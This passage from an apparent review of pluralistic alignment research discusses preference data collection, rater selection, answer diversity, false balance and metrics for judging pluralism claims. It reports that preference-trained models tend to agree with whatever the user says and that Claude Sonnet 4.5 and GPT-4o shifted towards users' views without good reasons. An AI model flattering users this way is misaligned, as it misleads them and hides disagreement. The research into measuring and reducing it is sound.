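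Halpern and colleagues point out that comparisons of two responses also can't reveal everything about larger sets. Suppose half of the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, and B is nobody's favourite. If the raters were spread evenly over all six rankings, every pair would still split 50–50, but B would be the favourite of a third of them. No amount of pairwise data could distinguish the two populations, but asking raters to pick the best of three would. This is a good reason to show raters more than two responses, even if they judge each response separately.

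### Which people to ask

None of these methods can represent people whose opinions nobody collected. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, compare building a preference dataset to running a survey. They recommend defining the target population, recruiting to match it, and publishing each rater's judgments instead of only an average. They cite earlier work that found disagreement in over 30% of examples in two preference datasets and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to plain error. A majority label therefore discards a lot of real disagreement.

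With a limited budget, a developer also has to decide whose ratings to pay for. Language models can predict preferences from a person's profile, but they predict some people much better than others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) collect human labels where they would help most and use a model to predict the rest. Each person has a score for how accurate their labels are. The value of another human label depends on how wrong the model's prediction is likely to be, how poorly the person is currently represented, and whether they belong to a group the developer has chosen to prioritise.

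In one setting, a label for someone with an accuracy score of 0.7 is worth about two and a half times as much as one for someone at 0.9, given the same expected improvement. The value doubles again if the person is in the priority group. With this setting, collecting true labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap in average performance between models trained only on predicted labels and models trained only on true ones. However, the people in these training experiments were synthetic characters with generated preferences. Real people might be harder to predict, and the savings could be smaller.

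A developer could use the same approach to collect expensive set ratings mainly from groups for whom a model is bad at predicting what makes a good set. Nobody has tested this, and the developer would still have to choose the groups.

### Questions with one right answer

Varied answers don't help with many questions, such as which Spanish-speaking country is the largest. Jain and colleagues therefore sort tasks into eight categories and define what kind of variety, if any, is useful in each. Responses to a factual question with a single answer shouldn't vary, solutions to a maths problem can use different methods but should reach the same result, and responses to a request for advice can offer different views. Their system identifies a task's category, then prompts the model for the kind of variety that suits it. This made answers more varied where variety was useful and kept them consistent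 elsewhere. They also argue that the apparent trade-off between diversity and quality may come partly from measuring both in the same way for every task.

Questions without a clear majority are common in opinion surveys. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that no answer had more than 60% support in 56.8% of the question–country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey results, and in 41.8% of those in a second collection. Its method, which combines predictions for different demographic groups, improved mostly on these divided questions, and its predictions stayed concentrated where people agreed. So a model can give more varied answers to contested questions without doing the same on the others. But survey designers tend to ask about things people disagree on, so we can't infer from these percentages how often chatbot users ask contested questions.

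### One user, one response

Users normally see one response, not the set it came from. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that variety across responses is therefore an incomplete goal. Models trained on human preferences tend to agree with what the user has just said. If 80% of users support a car ban, 20% oppose it, and the model agrees with each of them, its answers match the population exactly, but no user hears a different view.

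One proposal is to judge whether a model makes disagreement visible, and whether it changes its position because of a good argument or just because the user insists. In small tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on contested questions, both models often shifted towards the user's view without giving good reasons. The proposal's proponents acknowledge that someone has to decide which reasons count as good, and they still consider measures of variety necessary for what those measures cover.

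One reply is to put several views into a single response. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to do this directly, whereas an earlier system needed several specialised models and another model to summarise their answers. Variety across users still matters when a response can give only one answer, such as a random digit.

Sets can also help detect when a model only repeats what users believe. A developer could sample one set of answers for users who say they support the ban and another for users who say they oppose it, then ask raters whether each set mentions the best arguments on the other side. If the model is only repeating users' beliefs, each set will look one-sided when judged separately, even though the two would look fine mixed together.

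### Giving weak claims equal space

More variety can also make a model less accurate. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one of them. It cites research showing that including a false position can sway readers even when a fact-check accompanies it. Jain and colleagues warn that a model could misrepresent history if it varied its answers to encyclopedia-style questions.

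Set rewards can create false balance, because a reward for including both sides does not depend on the evidence for each. A quality gate helps only if it checks accuracy, since a false claim can be fluent and polite.

*MODS* (2025), a system for summarising debates, is designed only for questions with equally valid opposing views, so it excludes questions such as whether the Earth is flat. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they noted in 2024 that models had difficulty expressing certainty accurately. With either approach, someone still has to decide which views are valid. Experts can do this for the shape of the Earth, but on a moral question, people may disagree about exactly that.

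There is some evidence that current models resist false balance when users push for it. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), none of the three models tested retreated from the scientific consensus when users expressed scepticism, and a Llama model asserted the consensus more often. But these models hadn't been trained to give diverse answers, so the result doesn't show that a diversity reward would be safe.

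Matching the mix of views in a population avoids giving a fringe view half the space, but it has other problems. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) asks which population a model should match, since global users, local communities and experts may all differ. It also notes that opinions change over time and that survey results can reflect existing inequalities. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a popular view can be harmful, and suggest excluding unreasonable answers before matching the rest to the population.

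### What a claim of pluralism must show

Wu and Bodhwani argue that anyone who calls a model pluralistic should say which kind of pluralism they mean and whose judgements define success. The evidence then has to fit the claim. For a range of views, they recommend two measures:

coverage = supported views in the set / all supported views

validity = supported views in the set / all views in the set

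"Supported" means that people in the chosen population hold the view or consider it defensible, and paraphrases count as one view. If a survey finds five supported positions on the car ban, and a model gives four positions, three of them supported, coverage is 60% and validity is 75%. Most diversity scores used as rewards measure neither, because they count differences between responses without checking whether anyone holds the views expressed. PopAlign's more balanced pictures, for instance, came closer to a target its designers had chosen.

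An overall score isn't enough to show that a model matches a population. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two equally large groups, where 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that reverses the two groups' preferences still correctly predicts 50% overall, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. A small overall error can also hide a missing view. If people split 70–20–10 across three views and a model predicts 70–30–0, it misplaces only 10% of the total but omits the third view entirely.

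Checking subgroups requires enough people in each. If 20% of a random sample of 50 people hold a view, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so a model that predicts 12% could be right. With 1,000 people, the margin is about 2.5 points. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to report the size of each subgroup, the uncertainty, how they recruited people, and where the candidate responses came from. The source of the responses matters because raters can't choose a view that no response expresses, the problem that led to the Community Alignment dataset.

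Wu and Bodhwani surveyed 70 works, of which 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and a measured human population. Those 29 works made 38 such claims. Only four claims concerned the range of views, the kind of pluralism that set ratings suit best, and in none of the four was the range tested separately by country or subgroup. To fill that gap, Wu and Bodhwani propose asking several well-sampled groups the same contested question, collecting the positions each group offers, and recording which positions every group considers defensible. Researchers could then check whether a set that looks complete to one group leaves out something that matters to another.
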